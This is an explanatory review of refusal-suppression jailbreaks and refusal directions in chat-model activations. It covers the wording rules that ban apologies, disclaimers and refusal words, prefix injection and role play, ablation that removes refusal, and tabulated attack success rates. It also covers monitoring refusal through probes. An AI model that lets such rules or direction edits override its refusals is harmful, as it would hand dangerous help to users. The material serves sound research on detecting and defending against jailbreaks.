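# Refusal-suppression attacks on language models and their detection from activations

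## How chat models refuse, and how refusal is read from their activations

A jailbreak is any change to a prompt that gets a chat model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A refusal-suppression attack is a jailbreak that sets rules for the wording of the answer. Other jailbreaks hide the request in a story or append an adversarial suffix, a usually unreadable string that an automated search has found to prevent refusal.

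Suppose a user asks a chat model how to forge a doctor's prescription, and the model apologizes and refuses. The user then sends the same request with rules that forbid apologies, disclaimers and words like "cannot". This time the model writes out the steps. The second reply reads like any other helpful answer, and its text may not show that the model would have refused the request without those rules. But whoever runs the model can also record its activations, the thousands of numbers it computes for every word of a prompt, and test whether the attack can be detected from them.

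### Tokens, layers and the chat template

A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Almost all current chat models are transformers, and a transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. The running total for each token is the residual stream. If xᵢ stands for the vector of the i-th token, a layer updates it in two steps:

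x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention step brings in information from other tokens. The second step, a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats the process.

Here, an activation is the residual-stream vector of one token at one layer. This vector contains 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and 5,120 in the 14-billion version (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*).

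In the first formula, the list inside the attention step stops at xᵢ, so a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Rules that an attacker places after a request therefore do not change the activations of the request's own tokens, and only the activations of later tokens can differ. Rules placed before the request can change the activations of all the tokens that follow them, including the request's.

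Before a prompt reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of fixed markers for where the user's turn begins and ends and where the reply starts. The last token of the user's text is called the last instruction token. A few template tokens always follow it, and they are identical for every prompt. Their activations vary only with what attention has drawn from the text before them, which makes them a convenient place to compare prompts of different wording and length. The model also predicts the first word of its reply at the last template token, which matters because refusals tend to open with stock phrases.

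Researchers do not agree on which of these tokens to read, and a figure from one position is weak evidence about another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) treats the token just before the reply as the model's "decision state" for part of its analysis, but extracts a direction from a position that varies by model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B and the fifth from the end in Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), measured harmfulness at the instruction token and refusal at a template token after it.

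### The refusal direction and the refusal score

Most of this work starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They took 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, with no attack in either set, ran them through a model and recorded the activations at a given layer and template token. Then they averaged each set and subtracted:

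r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This is the difference in means. Averaging removes much of what is specific to individual prompts, such as a mention of a bank or a car. The remaining difference reflects what the harmful prompts have in common and the harmless ones lack. Each combination of layer and token position gives one candidate r. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on further prompts and kept one per model as the refusal direction.

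Projection and cosine similarity both use r to score a new activation x for refusal. Let u be r scaled to length one. The projection is u · x, the distance that x extends along r. The cosine similarity is (u · x) / |x|, which divides out the length of x and lies between −1 and 1.

In an invented example with two numbers per activation, harmful prompts average (3, 1) and harmless ones average (1, 1), so r = (2, 0) and u = (1, 0). An activation of (2.5, 4) has a projection of 2.5 and a cosine of about 0.53. Doubling the activation to (5, 8) doubles the projection but doesn't change the cosine. An attack that makes activations longer or shorter can therefore change the projection without changing the cosine, so results in the two units are not interchangeable.

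The choice of prompts matters at least as much as the formula. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, while *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* contrasts refused prompts with answered prompts from one dataset and reports the cosine. When a model refuses nearly every harmful request and answers nearly every harmless one, the two contrasts are nearly the same, and r reflects harmfulness as well as refusal. Later studies try to measure harmfulness and refusal separately.

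The difference in means can also pick up subject matter. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared it with the direction that a trained classifier found in Qwen3-1.7B. The difference in means absorbed content about topics and how current they were, while the classifier's direction aligned with the words that open a refusal. The refusals in that study were admissions of ignorance, so the finding does not transfer directly to safety refusals. Still, comparing harmful prompts about weapons and drugs with harmless ones about cooking also risks mixing topic with refusal.

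### Testing whether the direction controls refusal

Two sets of prompts that differ in any consistent way will have different average activations, and the resulting direction will separate them whether or not it has anything to do with refusal. A direction for "mentions explosives" might sort harmful from harmless prompts very well and have no effect on the reply. To test whether r affects refusal, Arditi and colleagues changed the activation along r and observed what the model did.

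The researchers removed the direction by subtracting each activation's component along it, x′ = x − (u · x)u, at every layer and token. The models then answered harmful requests that they had previously refused. To add the direction, the researchers shifted the activations at one layer, x′ = x + αr, where α sets the strength. This made the models refuse harmless requests that they had previously answered. The researchers also briefly examined how adversarial suffixes affect the same direction.

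Later studies also raised refusal rates by adding a direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) derived one direction from refusals due to lack of knowledge and another from safety refusals. Adding either generally made models refuse more of the prompts they had accepted. The effect was strong in a Llama model and weaker in a Gemma one. In *Always Refuse*, Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested the method against jailbreaks using WildJailbreak, a varied collection of adversarial prompts. The added vector raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 41% to 63%, and its refusal rate on the collection's harmless prompts from 5.2% to 7.1%. Their printed formula subtracts the unsafe mean from the safe one, the reverse of the order above. Either the sign is a mistake or the vector works in a way that Arditi and colleagues' account does not predict.

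A direction can predict refusal and still fail the causal test. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examined prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model continues from them. Across all layers and the first four generated tokens, the best single direction had an AUROC of 0.727 for refusal, meaning that a random refused case scored above a random answered one about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. Yet pushing the activations along the refusal direction under the strong attack restored no refusals at any strength, either at a middle layer or at the layer where the direction predicted refusal best. A monitor could still use such a direction, because it only needs to predict refusal. But predicting refusal is not enough to establish what causes it, and an attacker may be able to change the signal without changing the behaviour,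 or the other way round.

The original test works poorly on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, even without an attack. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that removing the direction measured at the end of the prompt turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers on a varied set of held-out requests. Because a reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its reply, the study also measured directions there. Removing the direction from the chain's last token reversed no refusals, and removing the one averaged over the whole chain stopped 88% of them only by turning the output into nonsense. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Beyond a Single Direction* that chain of thought disrupts simple steering of refusal. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 ordinary chat models, so their result applies most safely to models of that type.

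### One direction or several

Even in ordinary chat models, r may be only the most visible part of what controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for further directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They searched for directions by their effects rather than by averaging activations. Adding such a direction should steadily raise the chance of refusal, and removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

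Wollschläger and colleagues found whole cones of directions that controlled refusal. A cone is the set of all mixtures of several vectors, here mutually perpendicular, with no negative weights. They found cones of up to five dimensions in each model they tested, and checked each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time. The worst of these directions controlled refusal less well as the number of dimensions grew, but in the Qwen family this decline was smaller in larger models.

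Five perpendicular directions may not correspond to five separate mechanisms, because removing one can affect another in later layers. At a single layer, removing one of two perpendicular directions leaves the score along the other unchanged, but the layers that follow are non-linear. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one such direction, the other weakened in later layers, and vice versa. They therefore set a stricter condition, called representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer they consider. Several directions approximately met this condition and still affected refusal, though each generally had less effect than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these directions together made the model comply with more harmful requests than removing r did.

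This evidence is limited by how the directions were found. All of them were trained towards the same target replies, which Wollschläger and colleagues had produced by intervening on the difference-in-means direction. They concede that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. An optimiser could also find a direction that breaks refusal under intervention even if no prompt ever changes the model's activations along it. Wollschläger and colleagues partly address this second concern with adversarial suffixes, which they optimised both to weaken one of the independent directions and to produce compliant openings. The suffixes did weaken that direction and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, but because the search also rewarded compliant openings, the jailbreaks can't be attributed entirely to the weakened direction. Still, if a prompt can lower refusal along a direction independent of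 r, a refusal score computed from r alone could miss it.

Other studies also suggest that refusal involves more than one direction. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026), in *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, fitted several representative points to the harmful prompts' activations, instead of the one average used by the difference in means, and subtracted the harmless average from each. Removing the resulting set of directions suppressed refusal better than removing a single one. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *Refusal Beyond a Single Direction*, studied iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction it relied on, and repeats the process on what is left. They compared it with the difference in means on five open-weight chat models to see whether it could steer refusal equally well and offer finer control. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional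 Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, assumes that refusal occupies a subspace and offers a faster way to find it.

Joad and colleagues built 11 sets of prompts that models decline for different reasons, among them hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions too incomplete to answer, and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In Gemma-2-9B, each set gave its own direction, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between them and some pairs close to perpendicular. Adding any one of these directions had much the same effect on how often the model refused. At the strength they report for that model, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on prompts that deserve refusal and at least 93% on harmless ones. The manner of refusing varied with the direction, from moral disapproval to a terse statement of confusion.

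Directions are hard to tell apart when a model refuses almost everything, so the sweep over weaker strengths, which showed broadly the same pattern, is stronger evidence. The removal test is even more informative. Joad and colleagues pooled the prompts that each model had refused and measured the share of refusals that disappeared when they removed one direction. They also built a direction from a mixture of all 11 sets.

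| Model | Weakest single-type direction | Strongest single-type direction | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 14.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.1% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 0.9% | 73.5% | 87.1% |

Because the mixed direction is still one vector, the result undermines Arditi and colleagues' claim less than the paper's title suggests. One direction can control most refusals if the prompts used to compute it cover the relevant kinds of refusal. The paper also reports that removing the main safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the pooled test, where the same direction reversed under 2% of Gemma's refusals.

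Joad and colleagues use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation into a small number of more interpretable features, to explain the overlap. Some features recurred across the types of refusal, while many others were specific to particular styles or subjects. On this account, the 11 directions combine shared features in different ways.

Independent studies support a large common component. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* examined 14 languages and found that the direction transfers between them. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) computed refusal vectors for seven kinds of input, including combinations of media, and found that one component explained about 80% of the variance among these vectors. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), mistaken refusals of harmless requests needed substantially more components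 than refusals of harmful ones to reach the same share of explained variance. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) points out in a survey of the dispute that finding several dimensions in the activations does not show that anyone has to remove several to stop a model refusing.

The extra dimensions measurably help with reading refusal, which is a different task from removing it. In its prefill experiments, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* compared the best single direction with a probe, a small classifier trained on the full activation. The probe's AUROC was 0.12 higher, though this figure is imprecise because it comes from only 70 cases. Across four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the probe's advantage ranged from 0.06 to 0.12. AUROC rose with model size for both methods, reaching 0.85 for the single direction and 0.94 for the probe. Prefill attacks alter the reply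 rather than the user's request, so these results don't show how well either method works on refusal-suppression prompts.

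## What refusal-suppression prompts do to a model's answers

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, introduced refusal suppression as one of about thirty ways to attack a chat model through its prompt. They surrounded each harmful request with rules for the reply, placing the list before the request and repeating it afterwards. The list contains four kinds of rule:

- The reply may not apologize.
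- It may not include a note or disclaimer.
- It may not use any of eight words. Some, like "cannot" and "unable", are typical of refusals. Others are as ordinary as "as" and "it", which also turn up in stock refusals ("As an AI…").
- It may not contain negative sentences about the subject of the request, which rules out moral criticism.

Any of these rules could pass for an ordinary style instruction, since none mentions safety or contains an instruction to ignore the model's policies. The rules also affect replies that comply with the request. Under a different attack in the same study, GPT-4 explained what to shoplift and then added that stealing is illegal and unethical. The rules against disclaimers and negative remarks would have prohibited that ending.

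*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack more broadly, as any explicit instruction to comply and not refuse, even if it sets no rule about wording.

Researchers also use "refusal suppression" to mean an effect inside the model, such as a fall in its refusal score, which many kinds of jailbreak might cause. The phrase can also mean a direct edit to the model, such as removing the refusal direction from its activations, and the paper by Piras and colleagues on multiple refusal directions uses it this way in its subtitle. Anyone with a chat window can send a refusal-suppression prompt, whereas the edit requires access to the model's internals and leaves the request unchanged. A high success rate for the edit is therefore no evidence that the prompt works.

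Prefix injection is the attack most similar to refusal suppression. The user asks the model to begin its reply with a particular phrase, usually a cheerful agreement, whereas refusal-suppression rules exclude many possible openings. In a role-play attack, the user gives the model a character, such as an amoral adviser, who would have no reason to refuse. An adversarial suffix usually contains no readable instruction. Giarrusso and colleagues sort jailbreaks by mechanism and group refusal suppression with prefix injection, among attacks that give the model conflicting goals. They place role play and automatically discovered triggers in other families.

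Attackers often mix these techniques, which makes it hard to measure the effect of any one. In a red-teaming exercise, Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students attack Minerva-7B, an Italian-English chat model. Attacks from the conflicting-goals family appeared in 624 conversations and succeeded in 11.9% of them, compared with 6.4% of conversations with no recognised technique. Because most conversations combined several techniques, the difference can't be attributed to refusal suppression.

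### How the rules could lead to an answer

Wei and colleagues attribute the attack to a conflict between things a chat model has learned at different stages. Pretraining teaches it to continue text plausibly, and later training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Most of the time these fit together. The rules set them against each other in three steps:

1. The model has learned to follow harmless-looking instructions about wording, so it lowers the probability of the tokens that usually open a refusal.
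2. Another opening becomes the most likely one, often the start of an answer.
3. The model continues what it has begun, because text that starts to explain something rarely breaks off to refuse.

The account can be written as a product of two probabilities:

P(answer) ≈ P(no refusal at the opening) × P(answer, given no refusal at the opening)

Suppose the rules cut the share of replies that open with a refusal from 95% to 40%, and that half of all other openings lead to an answer. The share of requests answered then rises from 2.5% to 30%, even though the model is no more likely than before to complete an answer it has started. The formula leaves out replies that open with a refusal and then answer anyway. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which studied a different attack that samples many variants of a request, counted under 0.6% of refusal-marked replies as successes. After any other opening,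 the chance of compliance was 33.4% for a Qwen model and about a fifth of that for a Llama model.

A model can also open politely and refuse a few words later. The annotation guide in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) has categories for refusals that begin with sympathy, a statement of the assistant's purpose, or even partial agreement. In one example, the assistant offers help with creative writing and then declines to write fake reviews. Blocking stock refusal openings therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will answer, so the third step of the mechanism describes only a tendency.

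Wei and colleagues tested closed commercial models and could see only the models' output. They acknowledge that this let them confirm the account only indirectly. A direct test would compare the probabilities of the first few tokens with and without the rules. The output alone can't show whether the model merely lost its usual phrases for refusing or became less inclined to refuse at all.

### The 2023 test

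In late April and early May 2023, Wei and colleagues sent 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Half came from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, including every harmful prompt it gives as an example, and half from a red-teaming dataset published by Anthropic. Each model gave one reply per request, always choosing the most probable next token. Under this setting, the rules in a refusal-suppression prompt can change the reply by making another opening more probable than a refusal, even if refusals don't become rare.

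The researchers read every reply and labelled it a refusal, a harmful on-topic answer, or unclear. They did not grade the answers for accuracy or usefulness. The table shows the share of harmful on-topic answers.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Refusal-suppression rules | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rules about style only | 22% | 25% | 69% |
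| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% | 28% |

These percentages are rough because the test used only 32 requests. GPT-4's 25% is 8 answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 42%. Claude's 16% is 5 answers, with an interval of about 7% to 32%. The test is too small to show which model was more vulnerable to the attack. The intervals also assume the requests were a random sample, but the researchers chose them to cover particular kinds of harm.

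The inverted rules are a control with the same layout, but they invite the model to apologize, add disclaimers and use the banned words. Both versions were tested on the same requests, so the comparison is stronger than the separate intervals suggest. GPT-4 answered eight requests under the original rules and none under the inverted ones. If switching between the original and inverted rules made no difference, all eight changes would go the same way about once in 128 tries. Claude's five changes would do so about once in 16 tries, so they are much weaker evidence.

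This control shows that not every long list of rules around a request is enough to make a model answer it. But Wei and colleagues inverted all four kinds of rule at once, so the result doesn't show which kinds made the models answer, or whether the ban on refusal phrases was one of them. The inverted rules also aren't neutral, because they encourage apologies and caveats, although the models refused almost everything without an attack, so these rules could hardly have increased refusals.

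The style rules use the same layout as the refusal-suppression rules, but they restrict things like word length and punctuation and don't mention apologies, disclaimers or refusal. They did about as well as the refusal-suppression rules on GPT-4 and better on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Wei and colleagues explain this with the same mechanism, since a model that has learned to refuse in formal, professional prose has difficulty refusing in short words. That is plausible, but almost any restriction on wording could make the usual refusal less likely, which makes the account harder to test. The success rates also fit another explanation, that a model gives so much weight to unusual formatting demands that it gives less to the harm in the request.

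The attack succeeded much more often when combined with other techniques. Three such combinations succeeded on 56% to 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 66% to 84% with Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues then tried the two strongest on 317 new requests, and each succeeded at least 86% of the time on both models. They did not test the refusal-suppression rules alone on this larger set. They also did not test any combination without the rules, so how much the rules contributed is unknown. The combinations almost never worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not follow the more complicated prompts and failed even on a harmless question in the same form.

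Claude v1.3 refused every request under three of the four role-play attacks, including one that succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-4. Under the fourth, it gave harmful answers to 9% of requests. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, but that training evidently did not fully protect it against prompts that set rules about wording.

### Success rates on open-weight models

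Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) ran a larger test in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, as groundwork for a study of model activations. They tried 26 types of jailbreak, most of them from Wei and colleagues, on seven open-weight chat models with 352 harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates in percent. They describe the first four models as susceptible to jailbreaks and the three Llama models as strongly aligned.

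| Model | Refusal-suppression rules | Same rules, inverted | Prefix injection | Rules about style only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 83.5 | 4.8 | 66.5 | 83.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 72.7 | 2.3 | 85.5 | 84.1 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 48.0 | 1.4 | 66.2 | 84.9 |
| MPT 7B | 32.4 | 0.9 | 86.1 | 82.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.6 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 5.7 |

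With the rules in the prompt, Vicuna 13B answered 294 of the 352 requests and Llama 2 13B answered six. Sampling error is at most about five percentage points either way, so it does not explain most of the differences between models. The inverted rules failed almost everywhere, which replicates the result of the 2023 ablation on far more requests and on models from different developers.

Among the three Llama models, refusal suppression worked mainly on Llama 3.2 3B, although Ball and colleagues single it out as one of the few jailbreak types that worked on the family. Llama 3.2 3B was also the only Llama model for which they used the attack in their activation experiments. A longer jailbreak that combined instructions not to refuse with a hypothetical scenario and an optimised suffix succeeded on 78% to 95% of requests across the three models. As with the combinations in the 2023 test, its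 success can't be attributed to the wording rules.

Prefix injection worked better than refusal-suppression rules on three of the four susceptible models, by more than 50 points on MPT 7B. The refusal-suppression rules worked better on all three Llama models, as they had on Claude v1.3. Safety training may have taught these models to resist a dictated opening without teaching them to resist a ban on certain words. Neither study tested this explanation, but the reversal shows that the two attacks aren't interchangeable, even though Wei and colleagues explain both by competing objectives. The style rules beat the refusal-suppression rules by 37 points on Qwen1.5 14B and by 50 on MPT 7B, so rules that never mention refusal can be more effective.

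Two language models, Llama 3 8B and Llama Guard 2, judged the replies, and Ball and colleagues used the higher score, which tends to inflate success rates. One jailbreak scored 100% on Llama 3 8B because the model had repeated the question without answering it. The same judges found at most 4.8% success under the inverted rules, so they rarely mistook an ordinary refusal for an answer. They may have been less reliable with the odder replies that a successful change of wording can produce.

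Both studies took one reply to each request, with no randomness in the choice of tokens, so their success rates can understate what an attacker gets by asking repeatedly. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, with no jailbreak and an ordinary amount of randomness. For half the requests, a language-model judge counted at least one reply as a success. Nguyen and colleagues warn, however, that picking the best of many replies also magnifies the judge's mistakes.

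All the models in these two tests date from 2023 or 2024, and there is no known measurement of this attack alone on a model from 2025 or 2026. The closest figures are for persuasion attacks, a different kind of readable prompt. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested these attacks using one message and no automated search. They succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1, counting only replies that at least four of five judges found harmful. Simple prompts therefore still succeed occasionally on recent models, but refusal-suppression rules could succeed more or less often than these persuasion attacks.

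### Why counting refusal phrases fails

Ball and colleagues used language models to judge replies, and Wei and colleagues read the replies themselves. Many jailbreak studies use the simpler method of searching each reply for stock refusal phrases and counting the attack as successful if none appears. This method is especially unsuitable for refusal suppression because the prompt tells the model not to use those phrases.

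*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) gives a typical list of 18 refusal phrases, based on earlier work by Zou and colleagues, including "I apologize", "I cannot" and "As an AI". The 2023 rules exclude 13 of the 18 because they are apologies or contain a banned word. A model that obeyed the rules and still refused every request could therefore easily score as fully jailbroken.

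Wei and colleagues give a real GPT-4 reply as an example of a refusal. The prompt asked for GPT-4's favourite adult websites and included the refusal-suppression rules. GPT-4 began "Being an AI language model", said that it had no personal preferences and did not visit such sites, and offered to help with another subject. The reply contains no apology, none of the eight banned words and none of the 18 phrases on the list, so a phrase counter would record it as a successful attack.

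Rules of this kind can produce many such replies because a model can decline without using the wording they ban. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies refusals by how they convey that the model won't comply. It treats apologies and hedges as additions to a refusal, and it has a category for replies that contain no marker of refusal, where the reader must infer that the model is refusing.

A hypothetical test of 100 requests shows how large the error can get. Without an attack, the model refuses 95 in stock phrases and answers 5, so phrase counting gives the correct success rate of 5%. With the rules added, the model answers 20, refuses 30 in stock phrases and refuses the other 50 in different words. Phrase counting now gives 70%, but the true rate is 20%. The rules lead to some additional answers but also hide most of the remaining refusals from the count, so the error grows as the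 model follows the wording rules more closely. Comparing attacked prompts with unmodified ones doesn't correct this error, because almost all the hidden refusals are responses to the attacked prompts.

Nguyen and colleagues compared phrase counting with other scoring methods on eight jailbreaks, none of them refusal suppression, and three open-weight models. Phrase counting gave a mean success rate of 68.3%, while a language-model judge that also scored how specific and convincing each reply was gave 26.8%. The gap was widest for requests translated into languages with little training data, where phrase counting gave 96.0% and the judge gave 2.7%. They checked 50 selected replies from one model, Vicuna 7B, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. They did not have independent human labels for every reply, so they don't claim that the judge was always right, but a translated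 request is not an answer and phrase counting can't distinguish the two.

A reply can thus contain no refusal and still be useless to the attacker. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that attacks commonly failed because the replies were unhelpful, mainly due to the large amount of irrelevant material the attacks had introduced. Phrase counting can also make the opposite error and count a full answer as a refusal because the model apologized first. This error should be less common with refusal-suppression prompts because their rules discourage apologies, which widens the apparent gap between attacked and unmodified prompts even more.

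Despite these problems, phrase matching is still used because it is fast and free. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used a list of 30 phrases as its main measure for about 215,000 replies. It acknowledged that the list may miss creative or implicit refusals, and also reported results from a language-model judge. A test of refusal suppression needs at least a judge of that kind as a second measure, and having people read a sample of replies is better.

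The same mistake can affect research on activations. A study that sorts prompts into "refused" and "answered" by counting refusal phrases would put unusually worded refusals in the answered group. Any direction or probe computed from those groups would then partly track how the model words a refusal, which is what a refusal-suppression prompt changes.

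## How the attack shifts the refusal direction

Refusal-suppression rules might make a model less inclined to refuse, or they might only take away its usual phrases for refusing. Comparing the model's activations on a request with and without the rules, before it starts its reply, can help show which. Ball and colleagues made this comparison for refusal suppression and many other jailbreaks. More detailed experiments on single attention heads and single features used other attacks, so they are only indirect evidence about refusal suppression.

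### The jailbreak vector

Ball and colleagues ran each harmful request through a model twice, once alone and once with a jailbreak. Both times they recorded the activation at the tag that closes the user's turn, in one of the middle layers. Then they subtracted one activation from the other and averaged the differences over 282 requests:

v = mean(activation with jailbreak − activation without it)

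The result is the jailbreak vector for that attack and model. Both prompts in a pair contain the same request, so the request's subject largely cancels out. In a refusal-suppression prompt, the closing tag comes after the second copy of the rules, so the tag's activation can reflect the rules as well as the request.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, the first of which measures refusal. Adding the attack's rules moves one request from (3, 1) to (1.5, 3) and another from (2.8, 1.2) to (1.7, 3.2). The differences are (−1.5, 2) and (−1.1, 2), and their average is the jailbreak vector, v = (−1.3, 2). The attack lowers the refusal score, but the second number changes more, perhaps only because the prompt now contains style instructions. A jailbreak vector combines all the changes caused by the added text, including those that don't affect refusal.

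The average also includes attacks that failed. Qwen1.5 14B answered 169 of the 352 requests (48%) under the refusal-suppression rules, so at least 113 of the 282 pairs came from requests it still refused. The vector therefore describes how the rules change a prompt's activation on average, not what distinguishes a successful attack from a failed one.

### What the vectors have in common

Ball and colleagues compared the vectors of different jailbreaks within each of the four susceptible models (two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B). Every pair had a positive cosine similarity, and the mean for each model was between 0.49 and 0.66. The similarity was highest in the two larger models, Vicuna 13B and Qwen1.5 14B.

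Activations in transformers tend to cluster in a narrow cone, so even unrelated vectors could have positive cosine similarity. To check for this, the researchers built one control vector from requests translated into Italian, which rarely worked as a jailbreak, and another from pairs of happy and sad statements. The jailbreak vectors were much less similar to the Italian vector than to each other, and even less similar to the happiness vector. The gap was smaller in MPT 7B.

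Most of the readable jailbreaks add instructions to a request, but neither control does, so part of the shared direction could reflect the extra instructions. The inverted refusal-suppression rules would have been a closer control, since they have the same layout as the originals and almost never produce an answer. Ball and colleagues measured how often the inverted rules succeeded, but apart from the Italian control they built vectors only for jailbreaks that worked. Extra instructions can't fully explain the shared direction, though, because the vector for optimised suffixes, which contain no readable instructions, also had a positive cosine with all the others.

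In a 2024 version of the paper, Ball and colleagues plotted the shift for each prompt using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the data vary most. Prompts with the same jailbreak formed clusters. In the Vicuna models, the refusal-suppression cluster was near the cluster for the rules about word length and punctuation, which don't ban refusals. Wei and colleagues explain prefix injection by the same conflict between goals, but its cluster was near that of a role-play attack, possibly because the opening it dictated was in a villain's voice. The clusters were less distinct in Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B.

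The two sets of rules have nearly the same layout, and both worked well on the Vicuna models. Either similarity could explain their closeness. That closeness makes it less likely that the ban on refusal phrases accounts for most of the shift.

### The shift away from harmfulness

To find out what the vectors contain, Ball and colleagues compared them with a harmfulness vector. To compute it, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with as many of the same words as possible, then averaged the difference in activations between the two versions at the closing tag. Matching the wording makes the vector less likely to reflect differences in topic rather than harmfulness.

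Despite its name, this vector is very close to a refusal direction. The researchers subtracted activations on harmless prompts from activations on harmful ones at the end of the user's turn, the same method others use to find the refusal direction. When they added the vector to Vicuna 13B's activations, the model refused to say where to find online communities about gardening. A shift against this vector could mean that the model detects less harm, that it is less ready to refuse, or both. Researchers disagree about which.

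In every susceptible model except MPT 7B, the jailbreak vectors had moderately high negative cosines with the harmfulness vector. The exception may be due more to MPT 7B's harmfulness vector than to the attacks. In the example that Ball and colleagues print for this model, adding the harmfulness vector produced a short disclaimer about taking sides, followed by five suggestions for peaceful activism. If the vector controls refusal poorly in MPT 7B, its cosine with a jailbreak vector is not very informative.

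The researchers also measured the harmfulness score, a cosine similarity, at each of the 20 tokens before and after the end of the prompt. For plain requests to Vicuna 13B, the score rose quickly near the end of the prompt and then tended to fall during the reply. The score at the end of the prompt was lower when the prompt contained a jailbreak. The researchers compared twelve jailbreak types, including refusal suppression, at the closing tag and found a clear reduction in the score in most models. The reduction was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

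The size of the reduction did not predict how well a jailbreak worked. Requests hidden among poems caused one of the largest reductions but succeeded only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B. A role-play attack that cast Qwen1.5 14B as an evil confidant succeeded 96% of the time with a relatively small reduction. Within a given jailbreak, a lower score may still make the model more likely to answer, but comparing averages across jailbreaks can't show this.

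Jailbreak vectors remain similar even without the harmfulness component. Ball and colleagues removed it from each vector by projection, and the cosines between vectors fell by only a small fraction. Suppose two jailbreak vectors have a cosine s with each other and −c with the harmfulness vector. After the removal, their cosine is

(s − c²) / (1 − c²)

If s = 0.6 and c = 0.4, the remaining similarity is 0.52, a small loss. If c were 0.7, only 0.22 would remain. The small loss that Ball and colleagues found therefore implies that most of what the vectors share lies outside the harmfulness direction. It doesn't show which part makes the model answer, because a small component of a vector can have a large effect.

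### Removing the shift and adding it

To test the effect directly, Ball and colleagues took successful jailbreak prompts and subtracted a jailbreak vector from the activation of every token at a middle layer. If the vector captures what made the model answer, subtracting it should make the model refuse. They used 20 successful prompts for each type of jailbreak in the four susceptible models, none of which had been used to compute the vector. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. Llama Guard and the researchers judged the replies.

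The table shows the percentage of these prompts that still succeeded, averaged over jailbreak types. Without any subtraction the figure is 100% by construction.

| Model | Refusal-suppression vector | Same vector without harmfulness component | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0.4 | 20.4 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.8 | 25.8 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.0 | 25.8 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.6 | 5.0 | 71.4 |
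| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.9 | 18.9 | 57.2 |

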